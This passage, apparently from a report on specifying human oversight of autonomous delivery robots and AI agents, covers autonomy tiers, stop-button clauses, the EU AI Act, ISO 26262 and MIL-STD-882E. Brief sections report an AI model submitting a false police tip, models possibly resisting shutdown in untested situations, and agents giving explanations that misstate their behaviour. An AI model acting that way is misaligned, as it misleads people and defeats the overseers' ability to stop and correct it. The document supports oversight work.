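- the actions that it may and may not take
- its control envelope, meaning the safeguards around it, such as limits on payments, restricted access and logs

The tiers run from T0 to T4 and are partly based on J3016. At T2, a person approves every consequential action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task but asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a listed hazard. At T4, no one approves actions as they happen, software blocks any action outside the limits, and the system must put itself into a safe state if it fails.

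The list of actions captures differences in risk that the tier cannot. Hsu and colleagues sort actions into 12 classes, largely by how hard they are to undo, from reading a file to moving money or creating more agents. On this scale, an agent that reads files without supervision is less risky than one that drafts a wire transfer for a person to approve with one click. Ranking the two agents by how often people intervene would give the opposite order.

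The agent can be tested against each part of the claim. It fails on its domain if it keeps working after leaving it. It fails on its actions if its access rights would let it take a prohibited action, even if it never has. It fails on its control envelope if a safeguard is documented but missing from the running system. It fails on its tier if the logs show people approving everything by reflex, and it then counts as T3 even though its settings require approval. From the four parts together, testers can work out what setting to recreate, what to tempt the agent into doing, which safeguards to check and how the agent should respond when something goes wrong.

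One worked example is an agent that reviews alerts about possible money laundering. It may read customer data, draft an explanation and recommend an outcome, but an analyst must approve the outcome. It must not close a case, contact a customer or freeze an account. The claim lasts a month, or until somebody materially changes the model, tools or safeguards.

The proposal is a working draft that Hsu and colleagues have not yet tried on real deployments. They plan to check first whether two banks would describe the same agent in the same words, which is far from certain with 12 classes of action and 55 possible safeguards. The proposal also needs numbers to tell real approval from reflexive approval. Hsu and colleagues would measure how long people take over each decision and how often they edit or reject what the agent proposes, but have not settled on thresholds.

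### The robot requirement, rewritten

The delivery company can write the requirement for its first district in the same form. The conditions on place, hours and weather stay the same. Under those conditions, the robot and the operator divide the decisions as follows.

| Decision | Who takes it | What the robot does if it cannot continue or gets no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Steering round people and objects on the pavement | Robot | Stops at the edge of the pavement and calls |
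| Crossing a side street | Robot, if it can see clearly both ways | Waits at the kerb and calls |
| Crossing a main road, or any road where the pedestrian light is out | Operator, every time | Waits at the kerb |
| Leaving the mapped pavement to pass an obstacle | Operator marks a path and the robot drives it | Stays where it is |
| Backing off a kerb | Operator steers | Stays still with its lights flashing |
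| Stopping | Robot or operator, at any time | Stops |
| Continuing after snow or ice appears | Nobody | Stops in a safe place and reports |
| Anything not listed | Operator | Stops and calls |

The control limits are a top speed of 6 kilometres an hour, a software lock that stops a robot from entering a main road without an operator's approval, and a log of who made each decision.

The last row of the table, which assigns any decision not listed above it, is easy to leave out. Without that row, a programmer would end up deciding what a robot does when, for example, a child climbs on it. Giving unlisted decisions to the operator is safer, but each one then requires a phone call, so the company needs more staff when the list omits more decisions.

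Testers can check much of this table quickly. They can switch off a pedestrian light and see whether the robot waits, then leave its call unanswered and see whether it keeps waiting. But one success doesn't prove much, because a robot that wrongly crosses one time in 20 would pass a single trial 95 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below one in 20, testers would need 59 successes in a row in independent trials. So this form of requirement also needs a number, but the number limits wrong decisions, and a robot can't improve its score by not calling for help.

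The table also can't ensure that a robot recognizes when it should ask. If the robot mistakes a reflection on a dead light for a green signal, it will treat the crossing as an ordinary one. The trials should therefore include lights that are dirty, half hidden or in bright sun, as well as ones that are plainly dark.

### How many operators?

People who want a number can reply that the company still doesn't know how many operators to hire. The table requires 200 approvals a day at main roads, on top of the 80 calls. If an approval takes half a minute, the approvals add 100 minutes to the 240 that operators already spend on calls. One operator who is busy for 60 per cent of a ten-hour shift can work 360 minutes, which is just enough. But if the operator has to wait with the robot for a gap in the traffic and then watch it across, an approval might take three minutes. The total would then be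 840 minutes, and the company would need three operators for the same assignment of decisions.

A bad robot could also meet every requirement in the table. Suppose each of the company's 40 robots got stuck every ten minutes, stopped at the edge of the pavement, called an operator, and waited for a three-minute answer. They would all comply, but the company would need 20 operators.

This reply seems right to me as far as staffing goes, and the Defense Science Board's own complaint supports it.

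The board found that careless allocation of tasks had raised staffing costs. Writing the allocation down makes that cost easier to notice, but someone still has to measure how often each decision comes up and how long it takes.

The company could therefore add a rate and a time to some rows of the table. Calls about skips and crowds should have a ceiling, because a more capable robot would make fewer of them. Approvals at main roads and broken lights should not have one, because the only ways to reduce them are to choose different routes or stop asking for approval. The company needs a forecast for those rows so that it can put enough people on shift to answer.

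## The case for stating that people must be able to intervene

Suppose a delivery robot mistakes a flooded underpass for wet pavement and drives towards it. It doesn't call an operator, because its sensors have detected nothing wrong. The fleet is well under its limit on calls for help, and the contract leaves steering along the pavement to the robot. An operator who notices the water on the screen needs a way to stop the robot before it reaches the underpass.

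People who hold the third view would write the requirement around that moment. A limit on calls is an average, so a fleet can meet it and still have a robot that nobody can stop. An assignment of decisions works only when the robot recognises which situation it is in. The ability to step in also covers failures that nobody predicted and the robot hasn't detected. On this view, the ability is worth having even if operators use it once a year, like a fire extinguisher. The requirement should also stay useful longer than a numerical limit, since the city will still want somebody to be able to stop the robots however much they improve.

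### Intervenability

Herrmann calls this property intervenability. A system has it when its displays and controls together let people notice a problem, act on it and hand control back. One control isn't enough. Some office coffee machines have a knob that makes a single cup stronger, but Herrmann doesn't count that as a systematic design.

How a system returns to normal after someone interrupts it matters as much as the interruption. Emergency brake assistants in lorries sometimes brake needlessly when a car joins the motorway just ahead. Some drivers switch the assistant off at these junctions and then forget to switch it back on. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a set time, after which it switches itself back on and signals that it has done so.

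The ranking of interventions by planning effort also includes changing a setting to see what happens and scheduling a change for a future period. An operator might let one robot try a slightly higher kerb, or tell the whole fleet to avoid a street next Tuesday because of a school fair. The same ranking applies to systems that decide cases, where the simplest intervention is to reject a decision. For a buyer, the ranking is most useful as a checklist of what operators must be able to do. Operators of the delivery fleet need to be able to pause robots and take them over, and probably don't need the other interventions.

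Herrmann also argues that users should not have to monitor an AI system in detail or intervene routinely. If they have to, somebody should replace or reconfigure the system. One reason is that people will have many automated processes to look after at once, for example in a smart home, and no time to oversee each one. Herrmann cites the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, according to which intervening in every decision may be neither possible nor desirable.

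This is still mostly theory. Herrmann knows of no complete interface of this kind, only single features such as the party button on a heating system. The design rules are derived from older ones. Laboratory experiments are also difficult, because the interface is meant for exceptional problems that researchers can't anticipate or reliably reproduce.

### Five conditions to test

"People must be able to intervene" is no more testable than "little human supervision". An intervention works only if somebody has the authority to act, enough information to see the need, enough time before the harm becomes irreversible, and a working control, and if the system has a safe state to stop in.

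| Condition | What the fleet needs | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Any operator on shift may stop any robot without asking a manager | Read the staff rules and ask operators what followed their last few stops |
| Information | Live pictures, speed and planned path for every robot | Stage a fault and see whether an operator can identify it from the screen |
| Time | Enough warning to stop before the harm occurs | Time the whole chain, from the first visible sign to standstill |
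| Working control | A stop command that bypasses the driving software | Freeze the driving software, then press stop |
| Safe state | A stopped robot that doesn't roll or block traffic | Stop robots on slopes, at kerbs and on crossings |

People with formal authority to intervene may still not use it. Herrmann points out that many employees will dare to reject an AI system's result only if their organisation protects or encourages them. An operator who loses a bonus for late deliveries will hesitate to stop a robot, and so will one who has to spend half an hour restarting it.

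Dykstra (2026) warns in *Accountable partial understanding* that an AI agent can give a fluent explanation of its behaviour that does not match the actual cause, and argues that people need evidence they can inspect. When a robot in the fleet reports "path clear", that is only its own assessment, and the operator needs the camera picture to check it.

An operator can't prevent a hazard that develops faster than they can respond. At its top speed of 6 kilometres an hour, a robot covers about 1.7 metres a second. Suppose the picture reaches the screen 0.3 seconds late, an alert operator takes 1.5 seconds to react, the stop command takes another 0.3 seconds to arrive, and the robot then brakes at one metre per second squared. It will travel nearly five metres before it stops. If the robot is heading for an underpass 30 metres away, the operator has 18 seconds and can easily stop it. If it swerves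 towards a kerb two metres away, it will be in the road before the operator can stop it, and only its own safeguards can prevent that. The requirement should therefore list the hazards that develop too quickly for an operator, and engineers have to build protection against those into the robot.

Software can act faster than any robot, so its designers may have to build in a delay to give people time to intervene. In Cummings and Mitchell's test, the most automated drone software gave the operator 30 seconds to veto an attack. A bank could similarly wait ten minutes before releasing an AI agent's payments.

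### A clause with a stopping time

The delivery company could write the guarantee like this:

*At any speed up to 6 kilometres an hour, on wet or dry pavement and on the steepest street in the district, a robot shall stand still within two seconds of an operator pressing stop. This shall hold even if the driving software has frozen. A robot that loses contact with the control room for more than one second shall stop by itself, unless it is on a crossing, in which case it shall first finish crossing. After a stop, the robot shall not move until an operator releases it, and it shall be ready to move within 30 seconds of that release.*

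With a delay of 0.3 seconds and 1.7 seconds of braking, the robots would only just comply. Crossings are an exception because a robot can safely stand still on a pavement but not in the path of a bus. For the same reason, operators need a second command that sends a robot to the nearest kerb before it stops.

This clause is much easier to test than a limit on accidents, because testers can press stop whenever they like. They would need 299 successful stops in a row to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 100 fails. If each of the 40 robots made one test stop a day, that would take eight days. The trials have to cover different robots, streets and weather, or the 299 stops will be too alike to show how reliably the robots stop in other conditions. The trials also don't show that an operator would have noticed a danger.

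### The guarantee in law and company policy

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is probably the best-known rule of this kind. It covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applications or score people's credit. Providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

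- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together, the two articles cover four of the five conditions fairly directly. Neither gives a stopping time, and a single one would be difficult to set for systems as different as exam marking and power grids. Article 14 generally doesn't specify how often people must intervene, except in systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two people must separately confirm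 a match before anyone acts on it, though some police and border uses can be exempt. Like the city's rule about main roads, this requirement sets a minimum level of human involvement.

The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for most listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company should check the current amended text before planning around these dates. A pavement robot may fall outside the high-risk class, but a city could still borrow the Act's wording when licensing one.

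Microsoft's September draft of a code of conduct for its own AI models would require them never to resist correction or shutdown, and to treat any breach of the code as a failure, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The second rule supports the first, because a model that gains nothing by finishing a task improperly has less reason to avoid being stopped. Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that the 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027.

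Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October that companies should treat an advanced model like a powerful employee who might make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control. He wanted an authorised person to always be able to pause the model or shut it down mid-task, and the controls on what it can reach and do to be outside the model (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). He was writing after a series of incidents at AI companies. *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that in one of them, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a police homicide case.

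The draft code relies on the model's cooperation, while Nadella's brake has to work without it. The brake seems the better basis for a requirement because an inspector can test it directly, whereas a model that accepts shutdown in a hundred tests might still resist in an untested situation. A buyer would still have to specify how quickly the model must stop and what happens to unfinished work. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records, for example, could leave two incomplete copies, so a safe state might mean undoing the last step.

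### When nobody uses the ability

A control that nobody uses can break without anyone noticing. Suppose a hidden fault disables a robot's stop control once every 1,000 days on average, and nobody finds out until someone presses stop. If a company tests and repairs each control once a year, a real emergency stop will fail about one time in six. With monthly tests it will fail about one time in 67, and with daily tests about one time in 2,000.

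So the daily test stops, which take less than a minute per robot, should continue after the robots have passed their acceptance test. Operators should press the button themselves instead of leaving it to an automatic check, because their own readiness may fade too, although this drill won't teach them to spot trouble. Their authority to stop robots can also lapse without any change to the written rules. If a new manager starts asking operators to justify every stop, they will probably stop fewer robots.

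The fire extinguisher comparison therefore only goes so far. An extinguisher can hang unused for ten years because somebody inspects it.

### Limiting need and guaranteeing ability together

The bigger weakness is that a right to intervene doesn't limit how often the system needs help. Herrmann objects to routine intervention but doesn't specify how frequent "routine" is. If the delivery robots called for help 160 times a day instead of 80, they could still pass every test in the table of conditions.

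They would also make the guarantee harder to keep. On the queueing assumptions used for the old town, both operators are busy about 7 per cent of the time at 80 calls a day and about 23 per cent at 160. During those minutes nobody is watching the other robots, so nobody is likely to see one heading for an underpass. The company could keep one operator off calls to watch the screens. The other would then be busy for 40 per cent of the shift at the present rate, but for 80 per cent if calls doubled, well above the 60 per cent the company plans for.

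A ceiling on calls therefore helps to protect the ability to intervene, and one contract can contain both the ceiling and a stopping clause. The ceiling of 100 a day already covers only calls from robots that cannot continue. The stopping clause would apply at all times, however often operators had already pressed the button. Stops and test stops would not count towards the ceiling, because a supplier close to its limit might otherwise press the company to have its operators make fewer of them.

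The supplier is still responsible for robots that operators keep having to stop. Reviewers could watch the recording of each unrequested stop, and the contract could limit how many stops the robots make necessary. Reviewers will sometimes disagree about what a robot would have done next, so this count will be less precise than the count of calls. The contract should also protect operators from penalties for stops that prove unnecessary.

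Another clause could follow Herrmann's advice to change the system permanently when similar interventions become frequent. If robots called for help three times in a week from the same place for the same reason, the supplier would have two working days to change the map or the software.

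## How the required frequency changes the hazards that must be tested

Suppose the old-town fleet meets its limit of one call per robot-hour for a year, and the company then asks the supplier for robots that need no help in a ten-hour shift. Operators sometimes send a robot the wrong way, and fewer calls should mean fewer such mistakes. But operators also prevent accidents, and the new robots would have to handle alone the situations that used to prompt a call, so the safety tests cannot necessarily shrink.

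A hazard is a state of the system, such as a robot standing in a road, that can lead to harm under some conditions. Reducing interventions exchanges one set of hazards for another. If the company keeps its old test plan when it tightens the limit on interventions, testers will spend much of their time on hazards that have mostly gone away.

### The same fleet at three frequencies

The old town's 24 robots work 240 robot-hours a day. Under constant supervision, 24 operators would each watch one robot and correct it whenever necessary. At one request per robot-hour, two operators would answer 240 requests a day. If the robots made no requests during a shift, one person would be on duty for emergencies.

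| Hazard | Constant supervision | One request per robot-hour | No requests in a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator gives a wrong command | High | Medium | Very low |
| Nobody is in control after a handover | High | Medium | Very low |
| Operator misses or misreads a request | Low | High | Low |
| Link fails while a robot needs help | Medium | High | Low |
| Robot makes a mistake without detecting it | Low | High | Highest |
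| Robot fails to stop itself | Low | Medium | High |
| Operators are out of practice | Low | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements about how each hazard arises, but rough arithmetic supports them. If operators under constant supervision give each robot 60 commands an hour, and one command in 10,000 is dangerous, the fleet gets one or two dangerous commands a day. If operators instead give five commands at each hourly call, the fleet gets one dangerous command about every eight days.

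Missed requests for help are most common at intermediate intervention frequencies, because an operator who is already watching a robot doesn't need it to call, and a robot that needs no help makes no requests. At 240 calls a day, operators who mishandle one call in 200 will make about one such mistake a day. Link failures are also most hazardous at intermediate frequencies. Under constant supervision, the operator notices at once when the picture freezes, and a robot that needs no help can usually find a safe place to wait. Robots that call every hour get stuck in places they can't leave on their own, such as halfway off a kerb, and a failed link strands them there.

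Mistakes that a robot doesn't detect are different, because an operator can catch them only while watching. Suppose each robot makes one such dangerous mistake per 1,000 hours, and an operator who is watching catches nine in ten. Under constant supervision, one mistake gets through per 10,000 robot-hours. In the fleet with hourly calls, each operator spends 60 per cent of the shift on calls and divides the rest among 12 robots, which leaves two minutes an hour to watch each one. The operators catch only about 3 per cent of the mistakes, so one gets through about every 1,030 robot-hours, compared with one every 1,000 if nobody were watching.

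So nearly all of this protection disappears when the company moves from constant supervision to hourly calls, and very little is lost when it later gives up the calls. A city that starts to worry only when the supplier promises full autonomy does so after most of the protection is gone.

Without the calls, testers must also check how the robots handle the 240 situations a day that used to go to a person. If the robots get one in 1,000 dangerously wrong, they will make a dangerous mistake about every four days. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, testers would need 2,995 situations in a row without such a mistake. The existing fleet produces that many calls in less than two weeks, so the supplier could record them and replay them to the new software. But a hundred calls about the same market stall aren't independent tests, and the recordings won't contain conditions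 that the fleet has never met.

### Losing a layer of protection

The Department of Defense describes the human operator as an independent layer of safety, and its guidebook for testers warns that removing this layer shifts a lot of responsibility to the people who design, build and test the system. Operators spend years learning to avoid accidents, and engineers must build that knowledge into the machine. A person may also notice when information makes no sense. If a false satellite signal shows a delivery robot in the middle of a river while its camera shows a bakery, an operator will know that the location is wrong.

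Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) make a similar argument about test plans in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a paper for the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses. Operators' training and common sense prevent many failures that nobody wrote down, so before a machine takes over the task, testers have to think of those failures and check for them explicitly. For example, no operator's manual tells people not to drive a robot under police tape or into a dog's lead stretched across the pavement.

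The list of such cases is open-ended. Traditionally, spacecraft engineers could test each sequence of commands before sending it up, because people had written it. An autonomous machine chooses its own actions in response to what it meets, so there is no complete sequence to test in advance. People want autonomy largely for situations they can't specify beforehand, but testing normally starts from a specification of what the machine should do in each situation.

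Sparrow and colleagues also point out that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same time. Twenty-four robots with the same faulty update could all stop, or all drive into the same new glass bollard, on the same morning, whereas 24 human operators will make different mistakes on different days. The test plan should therefore include a case in which every robot calls for help at once. At three minutes a call, two operators would need 36 minutes to answer them all, and one person on emergency duty would need 72.

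Human oversight doesn't prevent every accident. The Department of Defense acknowledges that accidents involving its systems kill several people every year, even with highly trained operators. A remote operator is also less independent of the robot than one on the spot, because the remote operator sees the street through the robot's own cameras, and mud on the lens could block the view for both. The guidebook lists remote and delayed oversight among the factors that make safety harder to achieve, so a company can't assume that a person at a distant screen gives the same protection as a person walking beside the robot.

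### Controllability in the car standard

Two established safety standards use a person's chance of preventing an accident to determine how much engineering work is needed. The company can borrow their methods, although neither standard was written for pavement robots.

Engineers use ISO 26262, the international standard for electrical and electronic faults in road vehicles, to classify each hazardous event by severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often a vehicle is in a situation where the fault would matter. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, with higher numbers for events that are harder to control. At C1, at least 99 per cent of drivers could avoid the harm, and at C3, fewer than 90 per cent could. According to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*,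 only control by the driver counts, not control by the vehicle's electronics.

The three classes together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. Below A comes QM, for quality management, where ordinary quality control is enough. Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* reproduces the full table, which has these rows for the highest severity:

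| Exposure at severity S3 | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM | QM | A |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E4 | B | C | D |

For lower severities, the sum of the three class numbers determines the level. A sum of ten gives D, nine gives C, eight gives B, seven gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

Suppose a car's cruise control fails to slow down for traffic ahead. Cars meet such traffic on most journeys, and the failure could kill someone. If an attentive driver could nearly always brake in time, the event is C1 and the level is B. Without a driver, nobody can brake, so the event becomes C3 and the level rises to D. Engineers then have much more to prove about the same fault. For example, the standard's target for dangerous random hardware failures tightens from one per 10 million hours to one per 100 million.

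Suppliers of car parts object to this because the stricter requirements for driverless cars make parts more expensive and harder to reuse, even when a part contributes nothing to the automation and works and fails in exactly the same ways. Shah and Ibarra (2025) argue in *Controllability and Driving Automation* that when no human can intervene, analysts must either assume that the event is uncontrollable or depart from the standard by using another method. They propose redefining controllability to cover vehicles without a driver, but warn that a new definition could introduce risks that the old one kept out.

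The stricter level seems reasonable when nothing replaces the driver, because the same broken part is then more likely to kill someone. The objection is stronger when a separate automatic system could stop the car, since that system doesn't count toward controllability. However, the standard lets engineers split a level D requirement between two sufficiently independent parts, each built to level B. This takes extra work, but it makes the engineers show that the parts are independent.

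On the delivery fleet, the effect of removing the operator depends on how fast the hazard develops. If a robot mistakes a car park exit for pavement with the road 30 metres ahead, a watching operator has 18 seconds to stop it. This hazard could be C1 under constant supervision. It becomes C3 once an operator has 12 robots and watches each for two minutes an hour, and it stays at C3 when the calls end. Swerving off a kerb two metres away is C3 at all three frequencies because no remote operator can react in time. Reducing interventions therefore adds no work for the fastest hazards.

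### Control categories in the military standard

*MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's system safety standard, uses a similar idea for software. Analysts combine the severity of the possible accident with a software control category from 1 to 5, which describes how much control the software has and what could stop an accident if the software failed. They use this category instead of the probability that the software will fail, which is very hard to estimate.

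The standard gives little guidance on how to choose the category. Tran, Tran and Tran (2022), in *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems*, interpret each category and suggest rules for assigning it. The last two columns of the table below show the standard's index of software criticality, where a rating of 1 means the most work is required.

| Category | What could prevent an accident if the software fails | Example from the fleet | Index if someone could die | Index if someone could be seriously injured |
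|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Nothing outside the software can detect the failure and step in | Swerving off a nearby kerb | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | An independent person or device has time to step in, or acts on a warning from the software | Heading for a road 30 metres away while an operator watches | 1 | 2 |
| 3. Redundant | Independent controllers back one another up, or the software can't act without outside agreement | Crossing a main road after an operator approves | 2 | 3 |
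| 4. Influential | The software only supplies safety information that nobody needs urgently | Recording where pavements are uneven | 3 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | The failure can't cause an accident | Playing a tune on arrival | No safety work | No safety work |

At index 1, the developers have to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. At index 2 they no longer have to analyse the code, and at index 3 they don't have to analyse the design either. At index 4 they only have to carry out safety tests.

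A function can fall into category 3 with a human in the loop, but it falls into category 2 with a human on the loop and category 1 with a human out of the loop. For accidents that could kill, categories 1 and 2 have the same index, so an operator reduces the work only if their approval is required, not if they just watch. Under the car standard, by contrast, an attentive driver can lower the rating for the same kind of accident from D to B.

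The military rule seems the better one to use for a fleet with remote operators, because a driver sits in one car and has a strong interest in not crashing it, while a remote operator may have 12 robots and be on a call about one of them. Category 2 depends on somebody detecting the failure in time, but a supplier could easily claim it for any hazard that takes 18 seconds to develop, without checking whether an operator would be watching. On the figures for the old town, an operator would be watching about 3 per cent of the time. The function therefore belongs in category 1 unless an independent alarm draws the operator's attention.

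Tran and colleagues are similarly cautious, recommending that analysts start with category 1 and move to a less demanding category only when the design justifies it. Software that serves several functions takes the strictest category among them, so if a robot uses one vision program both to check roads and to photograph parcels on doorsteps, the whole program has to meet the standard for checking roads. Whoever steps in must also be able to act without the faulty software. The lock that keeps a robot off a main road until an operator approves therefore has to be separate from the driving software, or a single fault could make both fail.

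Anyone who quotes a category in a contract should check which version of the standard is current. The Pentagon issued revision E in 2012 and amended it in September 2023. A standards catalogue lists the amended version, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (Department of Defense, 2023), as the latest. Engineers have expected a revision F for years. In their briefing *MIL-STD-882E*, Pentagon safety officials DeLuca and Vega (2024) report that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard but had not yet decided whether to revise it, cancel it or adopt a civilian one. Some engineers already combine the military standard with the car standard, ISO 26262. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) explains how to use the car standard in a military setting, partly because the military one has little detail on how to reduce a risk once it has been rated.

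### One request, step by step

A classification shows how much work to put into a hazard, but not what to test. One way to work that out is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. STPA looks for instructions that could be unsafe even when every part works as designed, whereas older methods mostly look for parts that could break. The Department of Defense lists STPA among the methods for testing the safety of autonomous systems, and *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies it to the ways people could lose control of AI systems.

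Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They then diagram who controls what and what information comes back. For each instruction, they ask what would happen if it were missing, given when it shouldn't be, given at the wrong time, or stopped too soon. Finally, they work out how each of these could happen.

For example, a rule may require a robot to get an operator's approval before crossing a road where the pedestrian light is out. The loss is an injury on the road, and the hazard is a robot on the road when it isn't safe to cross. The robot detects the failed light, waits at the kerb and sends a request. An operator looks at a picture of the crossing and approves or refuses, and the robot crosses or stays.

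| What goes wrong | Test case | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Robot sends no request | Switch off a light and shine a lamp on it so that it looks green | Robot waits and calls |
| Robot sends the request late | Switch off the light as the robot approaches the kerb | Robot calls before any wheel is on the road |
| Robot sends a needless request | Use working lights that are dirty, dim or partly hidden | Robot calls no more often than the agreed limit |
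| Operator answers wrongly | Have the operator approve while a dummy cyclist is approaching | Robot stays at the kerb until the cyclist has passed |
| Nobody answers | Leave the request unanswered for 20 minutes | Robot stays at the kerb and repeats the call |

A missing request can have several causes. Sparrow and colleagues list possible reasons for a radar operator overlooking a threat, and similar reasons apply to the crossing. The camera may not have picked up the light. The software may have misclassified the light, or classified it correctly and decided that no call was necessary. It may have sent the call in a form that operators don't notice, or the operator may have missed it. The remedies range from a better camera to a louder alarm, so the robot needs to record what it detected and decided at each step to help testers identify the cause.

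A late request for help matters because the robot may have to wait for an operator. A robot crosses an eight-metre road in about five seconds, but with 12 robots per operator the average wait for an answer is about three minutes, so a request made from the middle of the road is too late to help. The robot must call from a place where it can safely wait for as long as the queue might last, which is a stricter requirement than calling as soon as it detects a problem.

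Needless requests take up the operator's time, even though the robot waits safely. If false alarms doubled the old-town calls to two per robot-hour, each robot would work alone for only 27 minutes at a stretch. The formula's limit would fall from 20 robots per operator to ten, but each operator has 12. A robot with a real problem would then have to wait behind robots that had called about dirty lights.

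Making the software less cautious would reduce false alarms, but it would then miss more of the lights that really are out. Sparrow and colleagues describe the same trade-off in cars. Tesla's driver assistance, as they understood it in 2018, ignored radar signals from stationary objects because there were too many false alarms, and left the driver to avoid real obstacles. Two Teslas hit stationary fire engines. Sparrow and colleagues argue that until engineers can reduce both kinds of error together, the best design will not generally be the one that gives people the smallest role.

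Testers should therefore measure both errors with the same software and settings. Otherwise the supplier could use a bold setting to pass the test on calls and a cautious one to pass the test on dead lights.

The easiest way to produce a wrong answer is to have two robots call at once from similar-looking kerbs, so that the operator approves the wrong one. A robot should keep checking for traffic after an approval, but its checks can't always override the operator, who sometimes needs to tell it that the object ahead is only a plastic bag. The requirement has to specify which obstacles an operator may tell the robot to ignore. These might include a bag but should not include a moving vehicle.

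Even when an operator responds, a robot can be stranded if each leaves the driving to the other. An operator might steer a robot off a kerb and turn to the next call, assuming that the robot has taken over again, while its software is still waiting for a command. The robot would then stay where it was, even with its rear wheels on the road. A robot might also stop waiting and turn back just as the operator's approval arrives, then act on the approval while facing the wrong way. Ordinary trials will rarely produce that timing by chance, so testers should deliberately send answers just before and just after the robot's time limit.

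At least six of the eight decisions in the company's table can produce a request. Combining six decisions with the five faults above gives 30 cases. Showing an error rate below one in 20 takes 59 trials per case, or 1,770 in total, many of which can run in simulation. If the company moves to robots that never call for help, most of these cases no longer need testing. It then has to test how the robots make the same six decisions by themselves, and whether they stop safely when they can't.

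### Hazards from the test itself

The company will probably want somebody to walk beside each new robot during street trials, ready to stop it. This protects the public, but it puts robots that are supposed to work without help under constant supervision. The trial therefore tests the hazards in the first column of the comparison above, but the company needs to know about those in the last column.

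The safety operator can also hide the faults that the test is meant to find. Suppose a robot approaches a kerb at top speed and should stop there by itself. The robot can stop in about 1.4 metres, but a person who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about four metres to stop it. To be sure of keeping the robot off the road, the safety operator has to decide to stop it before it would have started to brake. Nobody then learns whether it would have stopped by itself. Driving more slowly shortens both distances, but the operator still has to act first.

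The company could instead test self-stopping in a closed yard with a painted road and foam dummies, where no one needs to step in because a failure hurts nobody. On real streets, the supplier could replay the recording after each stop to see whether the software would have braked. The replay should be fairly reliable for the first second or two after the stop, but less so beyond that, because the people around the robot would have reacted to what it did.

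A safety operator may also fail to act. In 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian crossing a road at night. Video from the car suggested the driver was distracted. Sparrow and colleagues, writing before the official investigation had finished, consider this a possible failure of test planning, because the plan relied on safety drivers to do more than people reliably can. Investigators later faulted both the driver and the company's oversight of its safety drivers. Counting a safety operator as full protection is especially risky late in a trial, when the robots rarely need one.

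The Department of Defense points out that testers often have to begin before anyone understands all the risks. Staged faults can create new ones. If testers switch off a real pedestrian light, pedestrians lose it too, so testers should use a dummy light or close the crossing. A fault that an engineer adds to the software for a test can remain there when the robot goes back to work. If operators know that the test team is sending false calls that week, they may mistake a real call for a drill. Only the test leader should know which calls are staged, and operators should answer every call as if it were real.

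## How environmental uncertainty drives the need for intervention

In the old-town trial, the robots called for help once per robot-hour on average, and the company based its requirement on that figure. The figure depends on conditions in the streets as well as on the robots. A robot may go two hours without a call on a dry, quiet morning, while the same robot with the same software may call every 11 minutes on a wet market day.

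An intervention rate therefore means little without the conditions it applies to, which is why the NIST framework has a separate axis for the environment. The company can list some conditions, such as rain and market days, and measure how often they occur, but it can't do this for conditions nobody thought of.

### A rate for each condition

For the conditions that the company can list, the overall rate is a weighted average:

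overall rate = sum over conditions of (share of time in the condition × rate in that condition)

Suppose the old-town robots spend 90 per cent of their hours in easy conditions, where each calls 0.5 times an hour, and 10 per cent in hard conditions, where each calls 5.5 times an hour. The overall rate is then

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 1.0

More than half of the calls for intervention come from the hard hours, which are a tenth of the total. If the council adds market days and the share of hard hours rises to 30 per cent, the rate doubles to 2.0 calls per robot per hour, although the robots haven't changed. An operator who supervises 12 robots and spends three minutes on each call then has 72 minutes of work in every hour.

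| Conditions for one operator's 12 robots | Calls per robot-hour | Minutes of help needed per hour | Share of one operator's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All easy | 0.5 | 18 | 30% |
| 10% hard | 1.0 | 36 | 60% |
| 30% hard | 2.0 | 72 | 120% |
| All hard | 5.5 | 198 | 330% |

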